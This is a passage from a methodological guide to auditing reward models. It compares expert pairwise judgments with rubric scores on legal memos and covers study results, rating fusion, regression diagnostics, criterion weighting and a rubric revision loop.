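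Yang and colleagues then asked how well each format recovered the order that the prompts were meant to create.

| Lawyers' results | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality answer, per judgment | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks that put good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks that put excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
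| Tasks that put excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The advantage for comparisons is 0.758 on the first measure (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021) and 0.127 on the second (0.067 to 0.186).

The times aren't quite equivalent, because a rubric score covers one answer and a comparison covers two. This makes comparisons look even faster. But each lawyer compared the same three answers in every combination, so by the third comparison they had already read both answers. A fresh pair would probably take longer. At these median times, one comparison and two rubric scores would take about 11 minutes, minus any time the lawyer saves by having already read the memos.

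Two minutes is also little time to judge legal work. GDPval's experts averaged over an hour per comparison. A lawyer who chooses in two minutes is unlikely to look up a case and would probably miss the overruled one in memo B. In JudgmentBench, lawyers chose the higher-quality answer in 70.8% of comparisons in the slower half of their evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half. Slower lawyers may differ in other ways, but an audit that relies on the first pass to catch unlisted errors should give experts time to find them.

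### Why one gap is so much larger than the other

The rank correlation is based on pooled judgments. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. Yang and colleagues combined these with a Bradley–Terry model to rank the three levels, averaged the rubric scores to get a second ranking, and checked each ranking against the intended order. The win rate is the share of individual judgments in which the higher-quality answer came out ahead, with tied rubric scores counting as half a win.

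Pooling makes a weak but consistent tendency look strong. If each of 17 lawyers has a 66.9% chance of picking the better answer, and they choose independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, which is in line with the 83% to 97% of tasks in the table. With a 54.2% chance each, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. A gap of 13 percentage points between individual judgments therefore grows to nearly 30 points between majorities.

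The scale of the measure further widens the difference. Between guessing and a perfect result, a win rate rises from 0.5 to 1, while a rank correlation rises from 0 to 1. With three levels to rank and no ties, the correlation for a task can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

Averaging more rubric scores gives a more precise estimate of how the rubric ranks the three levels, but if that ranking is wrong, more scores won't correct it. Similarly, more comparisons won't correct a bias that the lawyers share.

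The smaller gap is usually the relevant one for an audit, because an auditor wants to know about a particular pair of answers and often has only one or two experts to judge it. JudgmentBench pools judgments about quality levels, and its lawyers almost never saw the same pair. One lawyer's locked choice matched the intended order about two times in three, so a single choice that contradicts the rubric is weak evidence that the rubric is wrong.

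### What the rubrics missed and what the lawyers may have rewarded

When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on individual rubric criteria, both answers received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one received more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. The two answers were often marked by different lawyers, so some of the cases where the excellent answer scored lower may come from one lawyer being stricter than the other.

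Removing the negative points left excellent answers above good ones in 53% of tasks, as before, and raised the other two figures in the table to 63%, so penalties weren't the main problem. Most answers didn't score near the maximum either. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of the matching items were about completeness. If an item checks whether a memo raises a point, a thorough discussion and a passing mention will often get the same mark. That would explain the ties, though a different set of rubrics might have done better.

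The comparisons also have a weakness, because the higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent answer. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

They split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L, then:

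$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the advantage over guessing is associated with length, and lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if the answers were equally long. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share unrelated to length. It also doesn't distinguish a bias towards length from a sound preference for more analysis, since the longer rewrite of a weak answer may have been a better answer.

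That 57% can't be compared directly with the rubrics' 54.2%, because the lawyers didn't score the rewritten answers against the rubric, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy rubric items too. It is still unknown whether comparisons would keep most of their advantage if both formats were used on answers of equal length. This matters for auditing reward models, which are known to give higher scores to longer answers. If the experts in an audit also prefer longer answers, their choices will agree with the reward model's and the audit won't reveal the problem.

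Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice picked the higher-quality answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or fewer. These groups had only seven and three lawyers, respectively. But if senior lawyers value something other than what the prompt asked for, picking the answer intended to be better isn't the same as recognising good legal work. The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real memos tend to be strong in some respects and weak in others, as memos A and B are.

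All eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the order better through comparisons than through rubrics, though partly for different reasons than the lawyers. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 0.890 with comparisons and 0.465 with rubrics. Much of GPT-5.4's difficulty with rubrics came from penalties. Removing them raised the share of tasks on which it put excellent work above intermediate work from 37% to 83%, but removing them made little difference to the lawyers' scores. A rubric change that helps an AI judge may therefore not help human experts.

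JudgmentBench supports including a comparison in the audit, but it can't show what happens when a rubric score follows. No lawyer both compared and scored the same answers, so the data contain no cases of one lawyer choosing answer A but scoring answer B higher. Yang and colleagues leave combining the two formats to future work.

### Fusing comparisons with ratings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both score and compare the same items. Their dataset, PPAINT, covers 150 Chinese paintings in three categories: flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. Fifteen specialists, five for each category, scored each painting from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colouring, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They also compared 612 pairs of paintings in each category on the same five dimensions, with ties allowed.

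Zhao and colleagues collected the ratings first and the comparisons after a two-day rest, so that the comparisons would not influence the ratings. An auditor would reverse this order, mainly to keep the ratings from influencing the choice.

Experts' rankings agreed more closely when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. Kendall's W, which measures how closely rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. One reason is that comparisons don't require experts to agree on what each score means, and the experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

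The comparisons also took about 108 expert-hours, against 7 for the ratings. As a check, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into implied choices on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, while their implied choices all agreed on 28.7%. This check equalises the number of choices but not the time spent on them, so it doesn't show which format gives more agreement per hour.

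Comparisons lack a fixed scale, so they can rank 50 paintings without showing whether the best deserves a 5 or a 3. Zhao and colleagues took the order from the comparisons and the scale from a few anchors, paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. For each combination of category and dimension, they looked for two anchors at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing the paintings with the least disagreement. Each combination ended up with three to six anchors, depending on the data.

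They combined the two using Elo, a rating method from chess. Every painting starts at 1,500. For each comparison, the method predicts the result from the current ratings and then corrects them:

$$E_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{\tau}\right), \qquad q_i \leftarrow q_i + K\,(o_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

Here q is a painting's rating, and o is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The constant τ controls how much a rating lead affects the predicted result, and K, which normally starts at 32, sets the size of the correction. If two paintings are both rated 1,500, the predicted result is 0.5, so with K at 32 the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An unexpected win moves the ratings further than an expected one. When an anchor is involved, K is 6, so that a few results don't move the anchor's rating far.

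After each pass through all the pairs, the method pulls every anchor 15% of the way back to a target, with the targets for neighbouring levels 400 points apart. An anchor with a target of 1,900 that has slipped to 1,800 moves back to 1,815. The other paintings adjust through their comparisons in later passes, and K shrinks slightly each time so that the ratings settle. After 150 passes, a curve converts the ratings into scores between 1 and 5:

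$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a q_i + b)$$

The anchors determine a and b, which are the same for every category and dimension.

To see whether the result depended on the method, Zhao and colleagues repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. They also ran both methods without anchors.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Average difference on the 1–5 scale | Groups with similar score distributions |
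|---|---|---|---|
| Elo and Bradley–Terry, both with anchors | 0.9951 | 0.157 | 15 of 15 |
| Elo and Bradley–Terry, both without anchors | 0.9993 | 0.282 | 8 of 15 |
| Elo with anchors and Elo without | 0.9896 | 0.343 | 12 of 15 |

Removing the anchors hardly affected the order, and if anything the two methods ranked the paintings slightly more alike. But the scores drifted, and the average difference between the methods nearly doubled. The figures with anchors may somewhat overstate the agreement, because Zhao and colleagues tried seven settings for the anchor spacing and the final curve, and chose one of the three that gave similar score distributions in all 15 groups. The two methods also share the same comparisons and anchors, so their agreement can't show that the scores are right.

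### From paintings to memos

In an audit, fusion would show whether the winner of a pair is any good, which comparisons alone don't. But paintings aren't AI answers, and a painting contains nothing like an overruled case that a reader can look up. The number of items is also a problem. Three to six anchors fixed the scale for 50 paintings, while an audit may have only two or three answers to each client question. The audit would need many more answers per question, or experts would have to compare answers to different questions, which is a much stranger task.

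Unlike the ratings, a rubric can have coverage gaps. A specialist who gives a painting 2 out of 5 for composition can consider anything about the composition, while a lawyer applying a checklist can only mark the items on it. Every lawyer who reads the five-item rubric literally will give memo B 9 out of 10, and that agreement would make the memo look like an ideal anchor. After every pass, the method would then move memo B, which relies on bad law, back towards the top of the scale, against the lawyers' own comparisons.

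An auditor who borrows the idea should therefore not choose anchors by agreement on rubric scores alone. One safeguard is to use only answers whose rubric scores fit the locked choices. Another is to ask experts for one more rating between the comparison and the rubric, such as how much work each memo would need before it could go to the client. They could then mark memo B down for the overruled case before seeing any rubric items.

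## Working out why the rubric and the expert disagree

Once an expert has compared two answers and scored both on the rubric, the auditor has three rankings of the pair: the expert's choice, the rubric totals and the reward model's scores. Leaving ties aside, either all three agree or one differs from the other two. Which one differs is a first clue to the cause of the disagreement.

### Three verdicts on 200 pairs

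In a hypothetical audit of 200 pairs of legal memos, the expert disagrees with the reward model on 60 pairs. The rubric matches the reward model on 36 of those and the expert on 24. The expert and the reward model agree on the other 140 pairs, but the rubric ranks 20 of those the other way.

| Verdict that stands alone | Pairs | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | No visible problem, unless all three share a blind spot |
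| Reward model | 24 | A reward-model error that the rubric already catches |
| Expert | 36 | A possible coverage gap, as with memo B and its overruled case |
| Rubric | 20 | Bad weights or marks, or a bias that the expert and the reward model share |

The rubric matches the reward model on 156 pairs, or 78%, while the expert matches it on 70%. An auditor who had only the rubric would flag 44 pairs as reward-model errors, and the expert would confirm 24 of them. The auditor would also miss the 36 pairs where only the expert disagrees with the reward model.

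The rubric and the reward model also tend to disagree with the expert on the same pairs. The reward model disagrees with the expert on 64% of the 56 pairs where the rubric does too, but on only 17% of the 144 pairs where the rubric agrees with the expert. The rubric and the reward model may both reward something visible, such as thoroughness, and miss the same legal errors. Another possible explanation is that the expert was wrong on some pairs, which would make both look wrong.

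The rubric may not be at fault in the 20 pairs where it disagrees with both the expert and the reward model. Those two may both have preferred the longer memo, as JudgmentBench's lawyers tended to do, in which case the rubric could be the only verdict that length didn't affect. The auditor should check the lengths in those pairs before changing any weights.

Ties need a separate count, because they can far outnumber contradictions. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two AI answers and also scored both on a scale from −2 to 2. The chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one on accuracy in only 2.1% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 4.0%. It scored no higher on accuracy in 39.0% and on harmlessness in 46.0%. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion, so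 something else must have decided the choice. Clinicians may have adjusted their scores to fit their choices, which could partly explain the low contradiction rates.

### How often experts disagree with each other

The 36 pairs are leads for the auditor to follow up, because another expert might have sided with the reward model on many of them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

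Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for agreement by chance. With two options and chance agreement of 50%, it comes to:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.714 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.428$$

The experts' agreement was therefore 43% of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues had removed reports with evident errors and kept only the two best for each question, so the reports in each pair were close in quality. Experts would probably agree more often on answers that varied more in quality.

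At that rate, two lawyers in the invented audit would disagree on about 57 of the 200 pairs. The expert and the reward model disagree on 60, so the reward model agrees with this expert about as often as another lawyer would.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model trained on such labels. That seems too low, since a model could learn to pick whichever answer most experts prefer. Suppose every pair is equally hard, and each expert independently picks the consensus answer with probability p. Two experts agree when both pick it or both miss it:

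$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.714 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.83$$

A model that always picked the consensus answer would then match a single expert 83% of the time, so one expert's choice on one pair proves little. Over 200 pairs, the expert would depart from the consensus on about 34. On many of those, the rubric and the reward model will both agree with the consensus, which could account for a good share of the 36.

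Experts also disagree when they mark single criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on a medical AI benchmark. Usually two physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was noise, and the data can't separate the two. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. An auditor is therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement by replacing a few harsh graders.

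### Sorting a disagreement into five causes

A conflict between the rubric and the expert can come from a missing item, a wrong weight, a misgraded item, an expert slip or a real difference between schools of practice. The auditor can test for these in an order that starts with the cheapest check:

1. Check whether the expert's written reason is true. If the supposedly overruled case is still good law, the expert slipped. If the reason is too vague to check, show the expert the same pair some weeks later with the order reversed. A changed choice points to a slip or a very close call.
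2. Look for a rubric item that covers the reason. If there is one, have another grader mark it on both answers without seeing the first marks. If the corrected marks change the winner, the cause was a misgraded item.
3. If the marks are right and the item favours the expert's answer, but other items outweigh it, suspect a wrong weight.
4. If no item covers the reason, have a second expert compare the pair without seeing the first expert's choice. If the second expert picks the same answer for the same reason, the rubric is probably missing an item.
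5. If the second expert picks the other answer, show each expert the other's reason. If they accept the same facts and still disagree, look for the same division on other pairs. A consistent division suggests two schools of practice.

Some disagreements have two causes. One item in the liability-clause rubric required a decision that is still good law. The item was misgraded, but correcting the grade still left memo B ahead, so the item's weight of 2 was wrong too. Any weight above 3 would put memo A ahead.

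Schools of practice are harder to recognise. One lawyer might want a memo to give a firm prediction, and another might want it to set out both outcomes and leave the choice to the client, though neither has made a mistake. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 taxonomy of annotator disagreement, similarly distinguishes systematic from random variation. Slips are random, but when lawyers disagree because they belong to different schools, the same lawyers should keep taking the same side.

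Many disagreements turn out to be errors or compatible answers. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators sorted their own disagreements into errors, subjective readings and cases where both annotations were right. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% on every question. People who review their own disagreements have some incentive to decide that they agreed all along, which is a reason to bring in a second expert.

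An item's wording can suggest where to look first for misgrading. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark the same research reports on 931 criteria, and used keywords to sort the criteria into overlapping groups.

| Kind of criterion | Judgments | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative threshold | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
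| Mentions a point | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explains a point | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Makes a comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Lists several things | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| **All criteria** | **2,793** | **21.5%** |

The quantitative and listing groups are too small to support firm conclusions. In 75% of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked a criterion as met and Claude marked it as not met. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from Gemini being more generous than Claude, and rewording the items might not remove it. Human experts may find different items difficult, so an auditor should calculate the same table from the experts' marks.

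A second expert should also review a random sample of the pairs on which the first expert and the reward model agreed. Suppose the sorting shows that 10 of the 36 choices were slips. Correcting them would cut the reward model's misses from 60 to 50. But the first expert will also have slipped on some of the 140 pairs where their choice matched the reward model's, and those slips hide real misses. Correcting only the disagreements would therefore make the reward model look more accurate than it is.

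### When to settle a split and when to report it

Experts should settle a disagreement when they can check the answer against something other than their own preferences, such as whether a court has overruled a case or whether a memo contains a calculation that one grader missed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this kind of disagreement noise and recommends fixing the mistake or the instructions that caused it. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal, which researchers should record and analyse.

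Before asking experts to settle a disagreement, the auditor should check whether the task gave them enough information. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split between physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference (odds ratio 1.01). Two lawyers may disagree about a liability clause because the request didn't name the jurisdiction. Adding the jurisdiction and repeating the comparison would help more than asking a third lawyer. Adding missing details won't remove most splits, though, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

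If the experts know the same facts, have read each other's reasons and still disagree, the auditor should report the split rather than ask a third lawyer to break the tie. The outcome could depend on which lawyer the auditor picked, and the audit would then count the reward model as wrong if its scores matched a reasonable minority view.

Disagreements of this kind are common in the data used to train reward models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one general-purpose dataset and 24% in another. In samples of these pairs, they attributed most of the disagreements to unclear requests or to differing tastes in things such as length and format. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

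They also found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. An auditor can test for this problem using pairs that split the experts evenly, on which a well-calibrated reward model should show small score gaps. If the gaps are large, training with the reward model will push the language model towards one school of practice, and the audit should report this as a separate finding.

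### Regressing choices on the rubric items

Sorting pairs one at a time takes many expert hours. A regression can pick out the pairs that most need attention. It predicts the expert's choice from the differences between the two answers' marks:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{expert picks A})}{P(\text{expert picks B})} = \delta + \sum_k \beta_k\,(v_{kA} - v_{kB})$$

Here v is 1 if an answer meets item k and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β is the weight that the choices imply for that item, and δ accounts for any tendency to pick the answer in position A. Guo and colleagues fitted a similar model to set rubric weights. The choices that the model predicts badly are the useful output for finding gaps.

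Suppose the fitted coefficients are 1.2 for working out what the client could recover, 0.5 for the counter-argument and 0.4 for the next step, with δ at zero. Memo A has only the counter-argument and memo B has the other two, so the sum is 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −1.1. That corresponds to a 25% chance that the expert would pick memo A, yet the expert picked it.

One such surprise means little, because the expert should make the less likely choice in a quarter of pairs with those odds. The auditor ranks all 200 pairs by the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, lowest first, then reads the expert's reasons for the pairs at the top. If several mention bad authority, the rubric probably lacks an item about it. To test that, the auditor can mark whether each memo relies on bad authority, add the difference between the two memos in each pair to the regression, and check whether the regression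 then predicts new choices better.

The model should predict each pair without having trained on it, or it will partly fit the disagreements it is meant to reveal. *SpeechCritic* (2026) did this with 302 comparisons of speech recordings, keeping comparisons from the same source together. A single score based on listeners' votes on five qualities predicted 93.0% of overall majority choices, and a more flexible model predicted 92.1%. The five qualities therefore left few choices for a missing item to explain. But if the same listeners cast both kinds of vote, a halo effect would account for part of the fit.

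The safety marks (accuracy and harmlessness) explained clinicians' choices slightly less well than length, clarity and completeness did. Elhassan and colleagues measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for one that predicts every choice with certainty. The fit was 0.551 with the safety marks, 0.588 with the other three qualities and 0.731 with every feature. The typical probability that the model gave to the clinician's actual choice was 73%, 75% and 83% respectively.

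Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The safety marks and the surface features also overlap heavily, since their separate scores add up to far more than 0.731. Although the regression shows that accuracy and harmlessness don't fully explain the clinicians' choices, it can't show that clinicians were choosing style over safety.

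Adding surface features to a regression of the expert's choices can still expose a bias. *DSArena* (2026) regressed 2,038 human choices between AI-written data analyses on nine measured features, including the number of figures, with separate terms for each analysis's position and the AI model that wrote it. In a legal audit, a large coefficient on length would suggest that the expert may be rewarding answers for being long.

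The coefficients are less trustworthy than the list of surprises. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that a linear regression can rank two criteria in the opposite order from evaluators when some combinations of marks are much more common in the data than others. This is a real risk in law, because a single error can disqualify a memo outright, and a model that adds up items can't represent that.

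As a simpler check, the auditor can take the pairs in which only one answer meets a given item and calculate how often the expert chose that answer. *PReMISE* (2026) uses this kind of count to drop criteria such as brevity, which may separate many pairs but favour the preferred answer only about half the time. In an audit with several experts, it's worth splitting the count by expert before dropping an item, because one that looks useless overall may be favoured by experts from one school of practice and disliked by those from another.

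Two hundred pairs are enough to estimate perhaps five to ten coefficients, and each legal task usually has its own rubric. The auditor therefore has to group rubric items into broader kinds, such as authority, completeness and advice, and use the weighted difference within each kind.

Some surprises will also never become rubric items. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used AI models to search for criteria that predict people's preferences in seven fields. For upvotes on short stories, they measured how often a model ranked the preferred story higher, where chance is 0.5. The score was 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144, and they estimated that more criteria would add almost nothing. A model trained directly on the stories still scored about 0.73 after they removed misleading cues.

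The written criteria did better in law, where they captured at least 85% of the preference that the trained model could predict. But those tasks covered patents, comments on proposed regulations and answers on a legal question site, and AI judges applied the criteria. The result might differ for client memos. When experts keep agreeing on a choice that no proposed rubric item explains, the auditor should keep those comparisons in the audit rather than force the reason into a vague item.

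### Weights from comparing criteria

When the sorting points to a wrong weight, the auditor needs a better one. Fitting weights to the same choices that exposed the problem is risky, for the reasons above. Another method is to judge which of two criteria matters more for the task, without looking at the answers.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, built a version with an AI model making the comparisons. The model sees every pair of criteria in both orders, and a preference counts only if both orders give the same result. The winning criterion gets a fixed ratio over the loser, such as 2 to 1, and all other pairs get 1 to 1. These ratios fill a table A, and the weights w are its principal eigenvector, which is the set of positive weights that satisfies:

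$$A\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Take three criteria from the liability-clause task. Valid authority beats both the recoverable amount and the next step, and the recoverable amount beats the next step. With a ratio of 2, the table and weights are:

| | Authority | Amount | Next step | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid authority | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Recoverable amount | ½ | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
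| Next step | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0.20 |

The eigenvalue λ would equal 3, the number of criteria, if the weights reproduced every ratio exactly. Here it is 3.05 because the ratios are slightly inconsistent. Authority is rated twice as important as the amount, and the amount twice as important as the next step, so authority should be four times as important as the next step, but it is rated only twice as important. If the next step had instead been rated twice as important as authority, the preferences would be circular, all three weights would be equal, and λ would rise to 3.5. When the inconsistency passes a set threshold, the method has the model repeat the comparisons with its earlier answers in view and keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

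On six benchmarks, these weights raised agreement with the preference labels by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. Having the same model assign all the weights at once helped less and made results worse on two benchmarks. The gains may be slightly overstated, since Yang, Pan and colleagues chose the ratio and the threshold separately for each benchmark.

They suggest having experts compare rubric items in specialised fields, where an AI model may not know which criteria matter. Comparing every pair would be manageable for a short rubric but not for a long one, since five items make 10 pairs and 20 items make 190. An auditor could ask experts only about the items whose weights seem wrong. If the experts rank valid authority first but mostly choose the more complete answers, the auditor should not change the weight before checking whether the experts had time to look up the cases.

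### Faulty checklists in clinical skills examinations

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall expert judgments for years. In an objective structured clinical examination, students move between stations and perform a task at each, such as examining a patient. An examiner fills in a checklist and also gives a global grade for the whole performance, for example from 0 (clear fail) to 4 (excellent).

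Borderline regression uses every student at a station to fit a straight line that predicts the checklist score from the global grade. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* explains that the pass mark is the checklist score the line predicts for a borderline grade. The fit also tests the checklist. If students with poor global grades often have high checklist scores, the checklist may be giving points for the wrong things.

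In *How to measure the quality of the OSCE* (2010), Pell, Fuller and colleagues used this test on an examination with 20 stations and 241 students. They wanted the global grades to account for more than half of the variation in checklist scores (an R² above 0.5). They also wanted the variation in scores between groups of students, who often had different examiners, to be below 30%.

| Station | R² | Variation between groups | Diagnosis |
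|---|---|---|---|
| 19, needlestick injury | 0.404 | 39.5% | Checklist gave too little emphasis to safety |
| 6 | 0.452 | 40.3% | Too many low-level items |
| 17 | 0.573 | 46.5% | Some groups had stricter examiners |
| 14, practical and medico-legal skills | 0.697 | 27.3% | No change needed |

Station 19 is the closest match to memo B. Weak students collected many marks for going through the right steps, but examiners failed them for making unsafe decisions. Pell and colleagues rewrote the station and its checklist. At station 6, they combined small items into broader ones. Station 17 had a reasonable R² but large differences between groups, so they suspected the examiners rather than the checklist. The method can also flag very poor stations. *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE* reports an R² of 0.160 for one station, while the other four ranged from 0.568 to 0.670.

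An auditor can't apply borderline regression directly to pairwise choices. The medical method uses a global grade, which rates one performance on a scale, while a pairwise choice only compares two answers. It also draws on hundreds of students doing the same task. To use it, the auditor would need many answers per task and an overall rating of each. The nearest equivalent for pairwise choices is the regression of choices on item differences.

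A good fit can also be misleading. Pell and colleagues note that if the descriptions of the global grades are too detailed, examiners may simply convert one score into the other, which inflates R².

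## Turning disagreements and missed failures into new rubric items

When experts repeatedly choose answers for a reason that no rubric item covers, the auditor can add an item for it. But a careless addition can make the rubric worse, because the new item may fit only the pairs that prompted it or even reward the weaker answer.

Even a carefully planned rubric will need new items later. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" after a qualitative study of people using EvalGen, a tool that suggests evaluation criteria and asks the user to grade some of a language model's outputs. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define those criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs users had seen.

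Drift can affect old items as well as new ones. A lawyer who has just come across an overruled case may start marking "cites at least one appellate decision" more strictly than before. After a revision, experts should re-mark a sample of earlier answers, including on items whose wording hasn't changed.

### The revision loop

The loop starts with disagreements that the auditor has traced to a missing rubric item. It also includes missed failures. For example, a client might report an error in a memo that the expert, the rubric and the reward model all ranked first.

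1. Collect the expert's written reason for each contested choice, with the passage it refers to. A missed failure has no contested choice behind it, so correct the error in a copy of the memo and ask an expert to compare the two versions without saying which is which.
2. Group the reasons that recur across tasks and experts. "The case in section 2 has been overruled" and "this statute was repealed" belong together, even though they come from different memos.
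3. Draft an atomic item, meaning one that checks a single thing.
4. Look for an existing item that already does the job. If no plausible answer could meet one item and fail the other, they are duplicates.
5. Set the weight by asking experts how important the new item is compared with the old ones, before they see how each weight would change the results.
6. Ask a lawyer who doesn't know the experts' choices to mark the item on held-out pairs.
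7. Accept the item if it usually favours the experts' choices and improves the rubric as a whole, using thresholds fixed in advance. Otherwise reject it, or redraft it and test it on fresh pairs.
8. Record the new version, including the item's text and weight, the pairs that prompted it, the test results and the candidates that failed.

### A new item for the two memos

To catch the overruled case in memo B, the auditor drafts the item "relies only on authority still in force". It doesn't duplicate the item about appellate decisions, because memo B meets that one and fails this one. If the new item has weight w, it adds w points to memo A's 6 and leaves memo B at 9:

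$$S_A = \frac{6+w}{10+w}, \qquad S_B = \frac{9}{10+w}$$

| Weight of the new item | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| No new item | 6/10 = 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 3 | 9/13 = 0.69 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| 4 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The memos tie at a weight of 3, and memo A wins at 4. This doesn't validate the item, since the auditor could have picked the weight to get that result. Lawyers also have to accept that valid authority matters more than any other item on the list, as a weight of 4 implies. Even at that weight, a memo that relies on an overruled case but meets every other item would score 10/14, the same as a memo with sound authority that leaves out the recoverable amount and the next step. If lawyers think a memo with bad authority should fail whatever its other merits, a binding criterion would work better than a larger weight.

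The wording also has a loophole. A memo that cites nothing doesn't rely on any outdated authority, so a grader who reads the item literally would mark it as met. Deleting the overruled case from memo B would lose it 2 points for the missing appellate decision but gain it 4 for the new item, raising its score to 11/14, ahead of memo A. The auditor can prevent this with a grading note that a memo citing no authority fails the item.

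The same item could be useful for other legal tasks, but its weight may not carry over. A weight of 4 is 29% of the total weight in the revised rubric here, but it would be only 9% in a rubric whose other items add up to 40.

The revision also means that old and new scores cannot be compared. Memo B's score falls from 0.90 to 0.64 although the memo is unchanged. To tell whether a language model has improved between two audits, the auditor has to score both sets of answers with the same version of the rubric.

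### Testing the item on held-out pairs

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures that suit this test. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the item favours one answer over the other. Precision is the share of those pairs on which it favours the answer that people preferred. Contribution is how much the rubric's accuracy falls if the auditor removes the item.

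Suppose the auditor of the legal memos has 100 held-out pairs, and the original rubric ranks 72 of them as the experts do. The new item scores the two memos differently in 12 pairs and favours the experts' choice in 10 of those, so its coverage is 12% and its precision is 83%. With a weight of 4, it changes the rubric's winner in six pairs, five towards the experts' choice and one away from it. Agreement rises to 76 pairs, so the item contributes 4 percentage points.

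Low coverage isn't a reason to reject this item, because most memos may cite valid law, and the few that don't are the ones the auditor most needs to catch. But it makes the test less certain. An item that favoured answers at random would get at least 10 of 12 pairs right about 2% of the time. If the auditor tested 20 such items, there would be about a 32% chance that at least one did this well.

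The more candidate items the auditor tries on the same pairs, the less reliable those pairs become as a test of the final rubric, so it makes sense to hold out another set that isn't used to accept or reject items. All the answers to one client question should go into the same set, or an item tailored to that question could appear to work more generally. An item that applies only to one question needs to be tested on new answers to that question.

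### From engineers' reasons to criteria

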